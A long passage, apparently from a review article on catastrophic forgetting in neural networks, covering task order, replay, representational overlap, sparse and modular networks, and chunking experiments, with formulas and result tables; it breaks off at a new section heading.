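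The same paper proves that forgetting still tends to zero as the sequence gets longer when tasks come in random order and each appears exactly once. Revisiting old tasks is therefore not strictly necessary for random order to help, provided that the later tasks are typical of the earlier ones. The guarantee takes effect slowly, because the part of the bound that does not depend on d falls below the largest possible forgetting only after about 38,000 tasks.

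Three further papers improved the rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) reached 1/√k. Dereziński and Dong reached 1/k^¾ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (April 2026) and 1/k two months later in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Ignoring constants, the earlier rate and these three give 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 after 10,000 tasks.

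AI models found the last of these proofs. It concerns the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving a system of linear equations one equation at a time. The method is mathematically the same as training a linear model on tasks with one example each. Google's Gemini Deep Think proposed a connection with functional analysis, but the references it cited did not contain the result. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro then used the idea to produce a complete proof.

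Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, prove that under random order with repeats, no method can guarantee that the expected loss over the whole collection falls faster than 1/k, because some tasks may not have come up yet. They reached this rate by penalizing changes to the weights and strengthening the penalty as training went on. When they published, the best bound for training without a penalty was 1/k^¼, so protecting the old weights seemed to bring a large advantage. The 2026 proofs show that training without a penalty also achieves the 1/k rate.

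Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof with explicit constants. For linear regression, expected forgetting after k randomly ordered tasks is at most

10 R² ‖w*‖² / k

where R is the most that any task's inputs can magnify an error in the weights. If R and the length of w* are both 1, forgetting after 1,000 tasks is at most 0.01. The largest possible value on their scale, which halves the squared error, is 0.5. They also prove a slightly weaker bound for linear classification, again on the assumption that one set of weights solves every task.

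A fixed cycle can be faster than random order. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) shows that for tasks with one example each, the speed of a fixed cycle depends on how strongly the inputs correlate. If all the inputs are perpendicular, one pass solves every task. A hundred such tasks take 100 fits in a cycle, whereas random draws take about 519 on average to reach every task at least once.

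*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein et al., 2025) studies greedy orders, which always move to the task most unlike the current one. In experiments with random regression problems and linear probes on image classes, greedy orders reduced the average loss faster than random ones did. In the worst case, however, a single pass through the tasks can fail catastrophically in a greedy order, but not in a random one.

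### What the theory isolates and what it assumes away

In these models, w* solves every task, so joint training can bring every loss to zero. The spatial gap is therefore zero, and any loss that remains after sequential training is part of the temporal gap. Training on the same tasks can produce forgetting close to 1 in one order and close to 0 in another, which is the clearest evidence that order alone can determine whether a model forgets old tasks.

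The results also show that the harm comes from training for a long time on data that no longer represent the earlier tasks. The simplest version of the view, in which any change in the data is harmful, is therefore wrong, and the size of each change is a poor guide to how much the model forgets. In a random order, the data change abruptly at almost every switch, yet forgetting fades. In the rotating order, each change is tiny, but the model almost completely forgets the first task.

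The assumption of joint solvability excludes tasks that contradict each other, where some loss is unavoidable whatever order the tasks are learned in. Evron and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that forgetting may even be desirable in such cases, because the new task may correct the old one. The assumption also excludes random errors in the targets and models too small to hold every task. It is most plausible for very large networks, which can usually fit all their training data.

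A further restriction is that the theory assumes a linear model, whose features are fixed. An ordinary network can overwrite the features that an earlier task relied on, and the theory does not cover this kind of forgetting. It may still describe very wide networks well, because they behave almost linearly under some conditions. It also covers only loss on the training examples, and a model may still get those right while doing worse on new examples of the same task.

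Evron and colleagues warn, based on their 2025 results, that researchers may credit a continual-learning method for an effect of the benchmark. Many benchmarks create tasks by dividing or scrambling a data set at random, which amounts to a random task order. In a long enough sequence, forgetting then declines without any special method. Tasks outside the laboratory often change gradually, as in the rotating sequence, and may be harder.

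### The gap between sequential and joint training

How much accuracy sequential training costs depends partly on what the network knows when it is tested. Researchers distinguish three settings:

- In task-incremental learning, the network knows which task each test example belongs to.
- In domain-incremental learning, it does not know the task, but the question stays the same while the inputs change. Evron and colleagues' example is a pedestrian detector that trains in one country after another.
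- In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes from all the tasks. Fusi's digit network belongs here if it has to pick from all ten digits.

The class-incremental setting adds a difficulty because the network has to compare classes that never appeared together in training. The network is also prone to classifier drift. Both problems largely disappear when the network is given the task identity, as in Störk's tests with a pretrained image network.

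Knowing the task is not always enough to prevent forgetting, as Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They trained a model with about 2.7 billion weights to turn camera images and a written instruction identifying the task into robot movements. There were five tasks for one robot arm, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, and five for two arms, such as folding a T-shirt. People provided the training data by steering the robot through each task 300 to 500 times. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly completed tasks.

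| Training method | Average score, one-arm tasks | Average score, two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Joint training | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Sequential training | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sequential training with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Comparing the first three rows separates the two kinds of interference, measured here in scores rather than losses. Joint training scored 4.3 points lower than separate models on the one-arm tasks and 4.8 points lower on the two-arm tasks. Sequential training scored a further 51.2 and 44.9 points lower, so the temporal gap in this study was roughly ten times the spatial gap. After sequential training on the one-arm tasks, the model scored 85 on the last task, pushing a box, and 0 on the second, hanging a cup on a rack.

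The separate and sequential models were trained for 4,000 steps per task, and the joint model for 24,000 steps in total, or 4,800 per task. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 45 to 50 points. However, the study lists only one random seed, so the much smaller spatial gap could easily differ in another run.

### Restoring the mixture with replay

If the order of the data causes forgetting, putting old data back should prevent it. Replay does this directly. Suppose stored examples of old tasks make up a fraction f of the training batches, the small groups of examples from which the program computes each step. The average step then follows a mixture of the two gradients:

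(1 − f) g_B + f g_A

The second term restores the pull towards weights that suit task A. In a linear model whose tasks have a joint solution, any replay fraction above zero is eventually enough to reach that solution, and a smaller fraction only slows training. If the tasks conflict, the fraction determines how the loss is divided between them. In the earlier one-weight example, where A requires an output of 1 and B an output of −1, 20% replay lowers A's loss from 2 to 1.28 and raises B's from 0 to 0.08. Replay can recover the result of joint training, but it cannot remove a conflict that joint training would also face.

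In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, replay drew 20% of the batches from old tasks. It raised the average score from 31.4 to 97.2 on the one-arm tasks and from 38.3 to 97.2 on the two-arm tasks. Replay and joint training both used 24,000 training steps in total, so additional training cannot explain why replay did better. Replay also did better than the separate models, so it must have done more than prevent forgetting.

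Zhu and colleagues attribute replay's advantage over joint training to conflicting gradients when all the tasks train at once, but they did not measure the gradients. On the one-arm tasks, nearly all of the advantage comes from pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay 100. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. The two-arm results are more consistent, with replay ahead on all five tasks by 7 to 23 points. Because the experiments used one random seed, it is safest to conclude that replay removed the loss caused by sequential training. More evidence is needed to show that it outperforms joint training.

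Forgetting depended heavily on how often the old data appeared. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's final score on each earlier task with its score just after learning that task. When 5% of batches came from old tasks, scores fell by an average of 21.1 points. At 10% they fell by 8.75, and at 20% they rose by 1.5. At 50% they rose by 8.68, but the model learned new tasks less well.

The number of stored examples could be small. With a store 20% of the size of one task's data, scores rose by 1.5 points. They still rose by 0.25 points at 2%, but fell by 8.95 at 0.2%. For the one-arm tasks, a 2% store holds at most ten recordings, shared among all the earlier tasks. The model therefore had to train on the old tasks often but needed few different examples of them, perhaps because its original training on a large collection of robot data had already given it most of the necessary skills.

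A harder sequence alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. Replaying 20% old data was no longer enough, and the model lost much of its skill at earlier two-arm tasks while it trained on one-arm tasks. Zhu and colleagues explain that one-arm data teach the model to suppress movements of the idle arm. They raised the replay share to 30% and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples. By the end of all ten tasks, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of only 2.7 points. The right amount of replay thus depends on how strongly the new data conflict with the old tasks, as well as on how much old data is available.

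Part of the shift came from how the researchers prepared the data. Before training, they rescaled the recorded movements to a standard range. When they recomputed the scale for each new task, the same number could stand for different movements in different tasks. Performance was best when they kept the first task's scale throughout.

### Data that come back on their own

Old data sometimes return without having been stored, as when a factory robot encounters the same objects again. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this is enough to reduce forgetting in ordinary networks. They first trained a network on handwritten digits, two at a time, in a fixed sequence. The network showed the usual forgetting during the first pass. When they repeated the sequence many times, its accuracy over all ten digits gradually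 improved, even though it fully learned each pair before moving to the next.

They then replaced the fixed sequence with one in which each task contained two digits drawn at random from the ten. A given digit appeared on average once every five tasks, and a given pair only once every 45. Over the first few tasks, the network seemed to remember only what it had just learned. Over a long sequence, its accuracy rose quickly, and with most training methods it matched that of the same network trained on fully mixed data. The loss on digits outside the current task also shrank with time.

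This nonlinear network behaves as the linear theory predicts for random task orders. Short benchmarks make forgetting look worse because a sequence of five tasks with no repeats ends before the improvement can appear.

Accuracy built up most reliably when Lesort and colleagues used gradient descent without momentum and blocked updates to the outputs for digits absent from the current task. This combination worked at every learning rate they tried, whereas Adam and gradient descent with momentum were more sensitive to the settings. Blocking those updates prevents classifier drift.

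Recurrence helped less when the tasks in between were very different. In another experiment, a network learned five classes of color images and then trained on other classes whose pixels had been scrambled. Even when every fifth task was the original one, the network's accuracy on it collapsed completely before the next time it appeared. After a single pass through the original task's data, accuracy was higher on later returns than on earlier ones. But this improvement in relearning is a poor substitute for replay if a system has to perform the old task at any moment.

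### Shifts within a single reinforcement learning task

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the training data can shift even if the task never changes. The program trains on the situations it encounters, and these depend on its policy (its rule for choosing actions), so the data changes whenever the policy improves.

A program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart often drops the pole at first, so much of its data shows steep angles. As the program improves, steep angles become rare. Further training then adjusts the weights almost entirely for upright positions, and these adjustments can spoil the response to a steep tilt. If something later knocks the pole sideways, the program may fail to recover it, although it could have earlier in training. The failure produces new data on steep tilts, and the program begins to relearn what it lost.

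Many reinforcement learning programs therefore store past experience and train on random samples from it, a form of replay within one task. This only partly restores the mixture, because the stored experience comes from older policies, which may have made different mistakes, and the program discards the oldest examples once the store is full. A sequence of such tasks combines both kinds of shift. When Pusch and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a balancing problem in turn, the data changed at each switch between versions and also within each version as the networks improved.

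## The view that overlap in shared weights is the main cause

On this view, networks forget because they store what they learn about different tasks in the same weights. If two tasks used entirely separate weights and there were no weight decay, training on one task could not erase what the network had learned about the other, however abruptly the data shifted.

### French's account

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, called catastrophic forgetting a direct consequence of overlap between distributed representations. A representation here is the pattern of activity that an input produces in the hidden units. In a distributed representation, many units take part in each pattern, and each unit usually takes part in many patterns. A lookup table, at the opposite extreme, stores each answer separately, so adding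 an entry doesn't disturb the old ones, but it has no answer for an input it has not stored. Networks can generalize to new inputs because their representations interact, and French concluded that the same interaction makes them forget.

French measured the overlap between two patterns of activity, a and b, by taking the smaller of the two activities at each hidden unit and averaging over all n units:

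overlap = (1/n) Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values at each unit are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.3. French suggested that interference is proportional to this average. The reason is that backpropagation changes the weights around a nearly inactive unit very little, so a new pattern disrupts an old one mostly at units that are highly active for both.

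French's remedy, activation sharpening, concentrates the activity for each pattern in a few hidden units. At every training step, the program raises the activity A of the k most active hidden units to A + α(1 − A) and lowers that of the others to A − αA. It then treats the differences between the old and new activities as errors and adjusts the weights from the inputs to the hidden units to reduce them. With French's value of α = 0.2, one of the k most active units at 0.6 rises to 0.68, and another unit outside that group at 0.5 falls to 0.4.

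French tested this by training networks with eight hidden units on eleven associations and then on one more. The networks then did very badly on one of the original eleven, so French counted the training cycles they needed to relearn it. Ordinary networks took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 and sharpening two cut it to 53, but sharpening three took 175, and sharpening four or more gave no advantage. The best result, with two units, fits French's argument that there are only eight ways to choose one unit out of eight, too few to give eleven inputs different patterns, but 28 ways to choose two.

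The measured overlap roughly tracked relearning time, which is good evidence that overlap affects forgetting in such networks. But faster relearning is a weaker benefit than remembering. French also expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalize, and left the question of how much for later study.

### Sparse activity in newer networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks restrict overlap. Each connection has an adjustable curve instead of a single weight. The curve consists of short pieces, and a training example changes only the pieces near the value that passes through the connection. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if no curve is active for both an earlier task and a later one, the network forgets nothing of the earlier task. Otherwise, forgetting is at most proportional to the longest stretch of any curve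 that both tasks use.

Rahman and colleagues tested these networks on addition problems much like McCloskey and Cohen's, starting with sums that contain a 1 and ending with sums that contain a 5. With decimal digits, the networks clearly forgot earlier sums, but they forgot less when the curves had more and shorter pieces. With binary digits, the loss on earlier sums rose by less than a millionth. Separation probably explains little of the binary result, because training on the first task had already sharply reduced the loss on the later ones. The tasks shared the rules of binary addition, so the network didn't have to relearn them for each task.

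The networks remained vulnerable to forgetting on image classification and language tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the data. They derive an expected overlap that scales as r^(dᵢ + dⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of dimensions along which each task's data vary and r is the radius of a curve's active region. But this expression grows with dimension only if r is greater than 1, so the experiments support the claim better than the formula does.

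Sparse updates have had more success in large language models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes models with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which the model reads for each input. Training on new facts changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for those facts and used little for its original training data. The model's score on a general question-answering test fell by 11% afterward, compared with 89% when training updated all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

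Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a smaller model and found a less favorable tradeoff between learning and forgetting. The model stayed within about one point of its original performance on two tests of old abilities, but gained only 2.5 points on medical exam questions. LoRA and full finetuning gained more but also forgot more, so sparse memory finetuning may have preserved old abilities partly by learning less.

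### Separate modules

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tests whether networks made of loosely connected parts forget less. Simulated animals live through three years of alternating summers and winters. Each season has its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the animals must learn which are which by eating them. An animal that remembers last summer's foods has an advantage when summer returns. An evolutionary program designs the animals' networks over 20,000 generations, selecting either for performance alone or for both performance and a small number of connections.

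Penalizing connections made the networks more modular and sparser, with a median of 35.5 connections instead of 82. Their median score was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for networks selected only for performance. (Eating everything, or nothing, scores 0.5.) In a control experiment, the program erased what the animals had learned each time a season ended, and both kinds of network then scored 0.91. The sparser networks' advantage therefore depended on carrying knowledge from one season to the next. The densely connected networks did better with erasure, because what they retained from summer hurt their winter performance more than starting afresh did.

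Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that sparseness, rather than modularity, reduced the forgetting. The networks also received the two seasons' foods through different inputs, which made them unusually easy to keep apart. The benefit depended on neuromodulation, in which signals inside the network turn learning up or down at particular connections. Separate modules are of little use unless learning is confined to the right one, and without neuromodulation the two kinds of network scored 0.72 and 0.70.

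### Nearly perpendicular directions

Tasks can also share every weight and still barely interfere, provided that they use different directions. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, give each task k a context key c(k), in the simplest version a list of random +1s and −1s with one entry per input to a layer. The layer multiplies its input x by the key, entry by entry, before applying its weights W:

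y = W(c(k) ⊙ x)

Suppose the input (1, 1, 1, 1) occurs in two tasks that require different outputs. With the key (1, 1, 1, 1) for the first task and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the second, the weights receive perpendicular inputs. Gradient descent changes W along the keyed input, so an update for one task leaves the layer's output for the other unchanged, even though it changes every weight. With random keys, the inputs are only approximately perpendicular. For a layer with 1,000 inputs of equal size, the typical cosine of the angle between two keyed inputs is about 0.03, compared with 1 for identical inputs. The resulting errors add up as tasks accumulate, but wider layers can hold more tasks before the errors matter.

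Cheung and colleagues tested the method on permuted MNIST, in which every task consists of the same handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a new way. The networks trained on 50 such tasks in turn, for 1,000 steps each. At the end, average accuracy on the ten most recent tasks was 97.6% with binary keys and 61.8% without keys. In the widest network, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task was almost unchanged after the other 49. The order and the data were the same for both networks, so the shift alone cannot account for the difference. The keyed network did have one extra advantage, since someone had to supply the right key for each task, during training and at test. (Other networks learn to produce such context signals themselves.)

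The method also shows that "shared weights" is an imprecise name for the problem, because forgetting depends on whether training on the new task moves the weights in directions that change the old task's outputs.

### Interference between distant inputs

Van Deventer and Bosman (2024), in *Distal Interference*, ask whether a network could avoid such effects for all possible tasks. They define distal interference as a change in a model's output for inputs far from the one it is training on. For a model f, one small step on an input v changes the output for another input x by approximately

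−η (∂L/∂f) ∇f(x) · ∇f(v)

Here η is the learning rate, ∂L/∂f is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at v, and ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. The two inputs overlap if the inner product of their lists is not zero. Some overlap between similar inputs is useful because it lets a model generalize. Overlap between distant and unrelated inputs is more likely to do harm.

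Their main theorem concerns models in which training can change the output for any input, whatever the current weights, and in which two inputs never overlap if they differ by more than δ in at least one coordinate. The number of weights such a model needs grows like zⁿ, where n is the number of input coordinates and z is about 1/δ.

To prove this, van Deventer and Bosman lay out a grid of roughly zⁿ inputs, all farther than δ from one another. Each input has a list ∇f that is not all zeros, by the first property, and these lists are all perpendicular to one another, by the second. A model with p weights can have at most p such lists, so it needs at least as many weights as there are grid points. A lookup table with 20 divisions per coordinate has both properties, and it needs 400 entries for two coordinates and about ten trillion for ten.

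The theorem rules out a guarantee against interference in networks of practical size, but only one that must hold for every pair of distant inputs and every setting of the weights. Real tasks may occupy a small part of the input space, and a modest network could still prevent interference between those tasks.

Van Deventer and Bosman also designed a spline network of practical size with a weaker guarantee, under which two inputs cannot interfere if they differ enough in every coordinate. After one training step on a single random point, its outputs at distant points changed about 60 times less than those of a wide ordinary network. But when the models learned a wavy surface over a square, one of 16 regions at a time, the spline network still retained only about the last two regions, as did the ordinary networks, while the lookup table retained all 16.

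### Forgetting as changes to individual features

The accounts so far describe overlap between activity patterns, weights or gradients. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, follow individual features, which are patterns in the data such as a curved edge or the color yellow. They assume that a layer encodes each feature as a direction in its activity, so that the activity for input x is

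a(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in x, and the feature vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes it. A layer can encode more features than it has units, but only if some of the vectors are not perpendicular. A later layer that reads one feature then picks up some of the others as noise. The capacity allocated to a feature measures how cleanly it can be read:

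Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

This capacity is 1 if φᵢ is perpendicular to all the other vectors. Two vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6 each have a capacity of 1/1.36, or about 0.74. If training on a new task halves the length of the first vector, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the second vector's capacity rises to 0.92.

When features are described as vectors, a network can lose a feature through rotation, when its vector turns towards others, or through fading, when the vector shrinks. The feature may also remain intact while later layers, still tuned to its old direction or strength, process it incorrectly.

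Masip and colleagues derive how this happens in a simplified model, whose output is w · a(x) for a list of readout weights w. After learning task A, the model trains on task B with a new readout w_B. The average change in a feature vector at each step is then

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w_B

Here γⱼ = w_B · φⱼ is how much the new readout relies on feature j, Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over B's data, and βᵢ is the average of fᵢ times the desired output. Two results follow:

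- If feature i never occurs in B's data, Sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and its vector does not move. Tasks with entirely different features therefore leave each other's feature vectors alone.
- If feature i often occurs together with features that B relies on, but now points to the opposite answer, the term in brackets is large and the vector moves a long way.

They tested the model on five tasks in sequence, with 80 features encoded in 20 dimensions, and scored forgetting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all features, forgetting was 0.33 if the features had opposite meanings in different tasks and 0.36 if old features still occurred but carried no information about the new task. It was 0.21 when every feature kept its meaning, because further training had strengthened the shared features and the old readouts no longer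 decoded them correctly. New readouts recovered nearly all the lost performance.

Separate features gave less protection in deeper networks. When Masip and colleagues put several layers before the readout, the model forgot somewhat even if the tasks shared no features, probably because features in deep networks depend on earlier layers, whose weights the tasks still share.

For a more realistic test, they trained an image classifier on five pairs of classes, each with its own output layer, and used a tool called a crosscoder to find approximate features and track them from task to task. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the feature vectors mostly faded and crowded together only a little. Restoring the original readout brought back accuracy only on the first task. Crowding increased more in a version with one output layer for all classes. The study used a small classifier and only four training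 runs, but it distinguishes overlap in the features that tasks use from crowding among the feature vectors. The tasks overlapped heavily in the first sense, because the tracked features stayed active in every task, but their vectors hardly crowded together.

### The same overlap in joint training

The main objection to the overlap view is that joint training uses the same shared weights, yet the network retains all the tasks. French's paper raises this objection in different terms. It calls catastrophic forgetting "crosstalk with a vengeance" because a single new input can wipe out old learning in a network far below its capacity, and it notes that the usual remedy was to interleave the training data.

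Mixing the data does not remove the interference. *FOGO* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on data in which half the classes had a tenth of the usual number of images. The gradients from the rare classes opposed those from the common ones throughout ordinary mixed training. Updates for common classes can therefore erode what the network has learned about rare ones, but training on the rare classes again in later batches repairs the damage.

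The reply on behalf of overlap is that a shift does no harm without it. Van Deventer and Bosman's experiment with the wavy surface makes both points, because they also trained the models on points from the whole square in random order:

| Model | Data from the whole square, mixed | One region after another |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Learned the surface | Kept about the last two regions |
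| Lookup table | Learned the surface | Kept all 16 regions |

Only the combination of overlapping representations and sequential data produced forgetting. The ordinary networks also learned region by region without forgetting when each region's 1,000 training points came with 1,000 random points from the whole square, labeled with the network's own current outputs. This form of replay needs no stored data and no change to the architecture.

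Overlap can even be useful when the new data agree with the structure a network has learned. Lehman and Stanley attribute forgetting to entangled representations, in which unrelated features depend on one another, rather than to shared weights themselves. They built a network by hand to compute the V-shaped function y = |x| so that both halves of the V depended on the same weights. They then trained it only on positive inputs, first towards a shallower slope and then back to the original one, and repeated this cycle 20 times. The left half, which was never in the training data, stayed close to its original shape. Networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent lost that shape much faster.

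The advantage depended on small steps and a compatible target, and it vanished when the new target was a sawtooth that broke the symmetry. In other networks, which drew pictures, adding spare units increased forgetting, although a simple overlap theory might predict the opposite. But Lehman and Stanley measured the left half only after the right half had returned to its original slope. Before that return, a perfectly symmetrical network would have changed both halves. Their result shows that shared structure can survive such changes and recover, but not that a network can keep an old task intact while learning a conflicting one.

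### Why the damage needs both

The curvature formula explains why each side can point to experiments in which its own factor seems decisive. Near a minimum of A's loss, the damage is about ½ Δᵀ H_A Δ. Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UCLIR*, separate this into a part for single weights and a part for pairs:

½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ Δᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ₘ Hᵢₘ Δᵢ Δₘ

Every term multiplies A's dependence on certain weights (H) by how far those weights moved (Δ), so a term is zero if either factor is zero. Aouaidjia and colleagues describe the second sum as a hidden cost, because moving a weight that seems unimportant can harm performance on A if A depends on that weight in combination with another. Splitting a network into independent parts removes the pair terms between the parts.

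The pair terms can also be negative. If A's only input is (1, 1), changing the two weights by +1 and −1 makes the first sum 1 and the second −1, so the sums cancel and A's output does not change. In this way, tasks can share all their weights without harm, as they nearly do with context keys.

For two linear tasks with one input each, both of length 1, the formula becomes very simple. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the inputs, and let e be the model's error on B when training on B begins. Training on B moves the weights a distance e along B's input, which changes the output for A by ce. The damage to A is therefore

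½ c² e²

The cosine c measures the overlap, and e measures how much the new data require the model to change. In the earlier two-weight example, c was 0.6 and e was 0.8, which gives 0.1152, as before. If either number is zero, there is no forgetting, however large the other is. In Ibrahim's circuits, for example, e was zero when the second task was identical to the first, so even complete overlap caused no forgetting. Halving either number with the other fixed reduces forgetting by three quarters.

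Joint training leaves the overlap c unchanged, but in the two-weight example it reaches weights that solve both tasks, so the overlap causes no lasting loss of performance on either task.

The effects of overlap and the task shift multiply, so the forgetting can't be divided into a share caused by each. Calling either one the "main cause" has a definite meaning only in a comparison that varies one factor and fixes the other. French changed the representations but kept the order of training, so the difference in forgetting came from overlap. Fusi compared mixed and sequential digits using the same network, so the difference came from the order of the data. Most networks in practical use are closer to Fusi's case, because their tasks overlap substantially in any order, and whether they forget depends largely on whether old data keep appearing in training.

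## The view that seeing data in separate pieces matters as much as the shift

When Fusi's network received the digits in five sessions instead of mixed together, each session brought different digits, and the network also lost access to the images from earlier sessions. A comparison with mixed training can't show how much each change contributed to the forgetting. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, separated the two effects by presenting data in separate pieces with no shift in distribution between them.

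### Pieces without a shift

Lee and Storkey randomly divided labeled image datasets into chunks that each had the same number of images from every class. They trained a network on one chunk at a time, making many passes over each chunk and never returning to it after moving on. All the chunks came from the same distribution, so if the network did worse than one trained on all the data together, a shift between chunks could not be the reason.

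Their main comparison used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), each split into ten parts. In the chunking version, every part contained all the classes. In the class-shift version, each part contained a tenth of the classes, and the network had to choose among all the classes when tested. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.72% with joint training, 63.35% with chunking and 53.00% with the class shift. Chunking alone lowered accuracy by 10.37 points, or 50.05% of the total drop. On Tiny ImageNet, it accounted for 46.69% of the drop. Lee and Storkey concluded that these results cast doubt on the common belief that forgetting is mainly due to task shift.

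Accuracy fell further when the chunks were smaller. With 50 chunks of 1,000 images each, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 45%. Lee and Storkey also tried six continual-learning methods on the chunks. Only two, both replay methods, did noticeably better than plain sequential training, and only when each chunk had about 500 images or fewer, which was the number of old images the methods stored.

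### The share without a remedy

The figure of one half depends on how the network trained. Lee and Storkey's main comparison used DER++, a replay method that Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. It stores a sample of past images, their labels and the scores that the network gave each class at the time. While the network learns new data, the method minimizes

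L_new + α‖z − h(x)‖² + βℓ(y, f(x))

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, z contains the stored scores for an old image x, and h(x) contains the network's current scores for x. The last term is the ordinary loss on an old image and its label y, and α and β set the strength of the two replay terms. The store held 2,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,120 for Tiny ImageNet.

DER++ greatly reduces the harm from a class shift but does little about chunking, so it makes the shift look much less harmful than it is to an ordinary network. Two earlier papers give the missing figures for plain sequential training on the same ten-task benchmarks. *Class-Incremental Continual Learning into the eXtended DER-verse*, by Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022), reports 9.43% on CIFAR-100, and Buzzega and colleagues report 7.92% on Tiny ImageNet. Lee and Storkey followed both papers' procedures. The papers'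 DER++ results, 53.63% and 39.02%, match theirs nearly in one case and exactly in the other, so it is reasonable to combine the figures.

| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 73.72% | 60.63% |
| Ten chunks, no shift | 63.35% | 50.54% |
| Ten class tasks, DER++ | 53.00% | 39.02% |
| Ten class tasks, plain sequential training | 9.43% | 7.92% |
| Chunking's share of the drop with DER++ | 50% | 47% |
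| Chunking's share of the drop with plain training | 16% | 19% |

The last row is a calculation that none of the three papers makes. For CIFAR-100, it divides the 10.37 points lost to chunking by the 64.29-point gap between joint and plain sequential training. It assumes that plain training loses as much from chunking as DER++ does, which fits Lee and Storkey's finding that the methods perform alike on chunks. Using the slightly lower joint-training accuracies reported in the earlier papers would reduce the shares to 12% and 18%. Either way, an ordinary network loses at least four times as much accuracy to the class shift as to chunking.

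Classifier drift towards new classes could explain much of that drop in accuracy, since a network that labels everything as one of the newest classes scores at most 10% on these benchmarks, but it can't explain all of it. When Buzzega and colleagues gave the network the task label for each Tiny ImageNet image, so that it had to choose among only 20 classes, plain sequential training reached only 18.31% accuracy, compared with 82.04% for joint training.

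Chunking accounts for a larger share of the lost accuracy when the remedy for the shift is better. Boschini and colleagues extended DER++ to update the stored scores and prepare the outputs for future classes. With 2,000 stored images, their method reached 59.14% on CIFAR-100, which by the same calculation would raise chunking's share to 71%. All these calculations use the same ten-point loss from chunking, so the share rises only because the shift does less damage. Lee and Storkey's result is therefore better evidence about what limits current remedies than about why ordinary networks forget.

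These percentages also depend on which of the two factors is counted first. "Shift" here means the harm that a shift adds once the data are already in pieces. If the network kept all its old data, the same shift would do little lasting harm.

### A more gradual shift

Lee and Storkey point out that real-world tasks often change more smoothly than these benchmarks do, which should make chunking relatively more important. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested a gradual shift in language models with roughly two to three billion weights. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, mathematics or programming, and kept the successful solutions. They then trained fresh copies of the starting models on those solutions in a single pass, either in their original order or shuffled. Both versions saw the data in small batches,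 but only the ordered version contained a shift, because as the original models trained, they changed which problems they learned from and how they solved them.

For each test problem, Shen and colleagues subtracted a model's final success rate from its best success rate at any checkpoint. The average loss was 4.7 to 12.4 percentage points with ordered data and 2.8 to 7.2 with shuffled data. Across six combinations of model and subject, 35% to 76% of the loss remained after shuffling, so the shift accounted for about a quarter to two thirds of it.

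The remainder probably overstates the effect of separate batches. Success rates estimated from a limited number of attempts vary by chance, and the best of several estimates tends to be too high. The ordered models also reached higher peaks, so their success rates had more room to drop. Still, the contrast with the class-shift benchmarks is large enough to suggest that no single percentage describes the share of forgetting due to a shift.

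### Lost examples and lost skills

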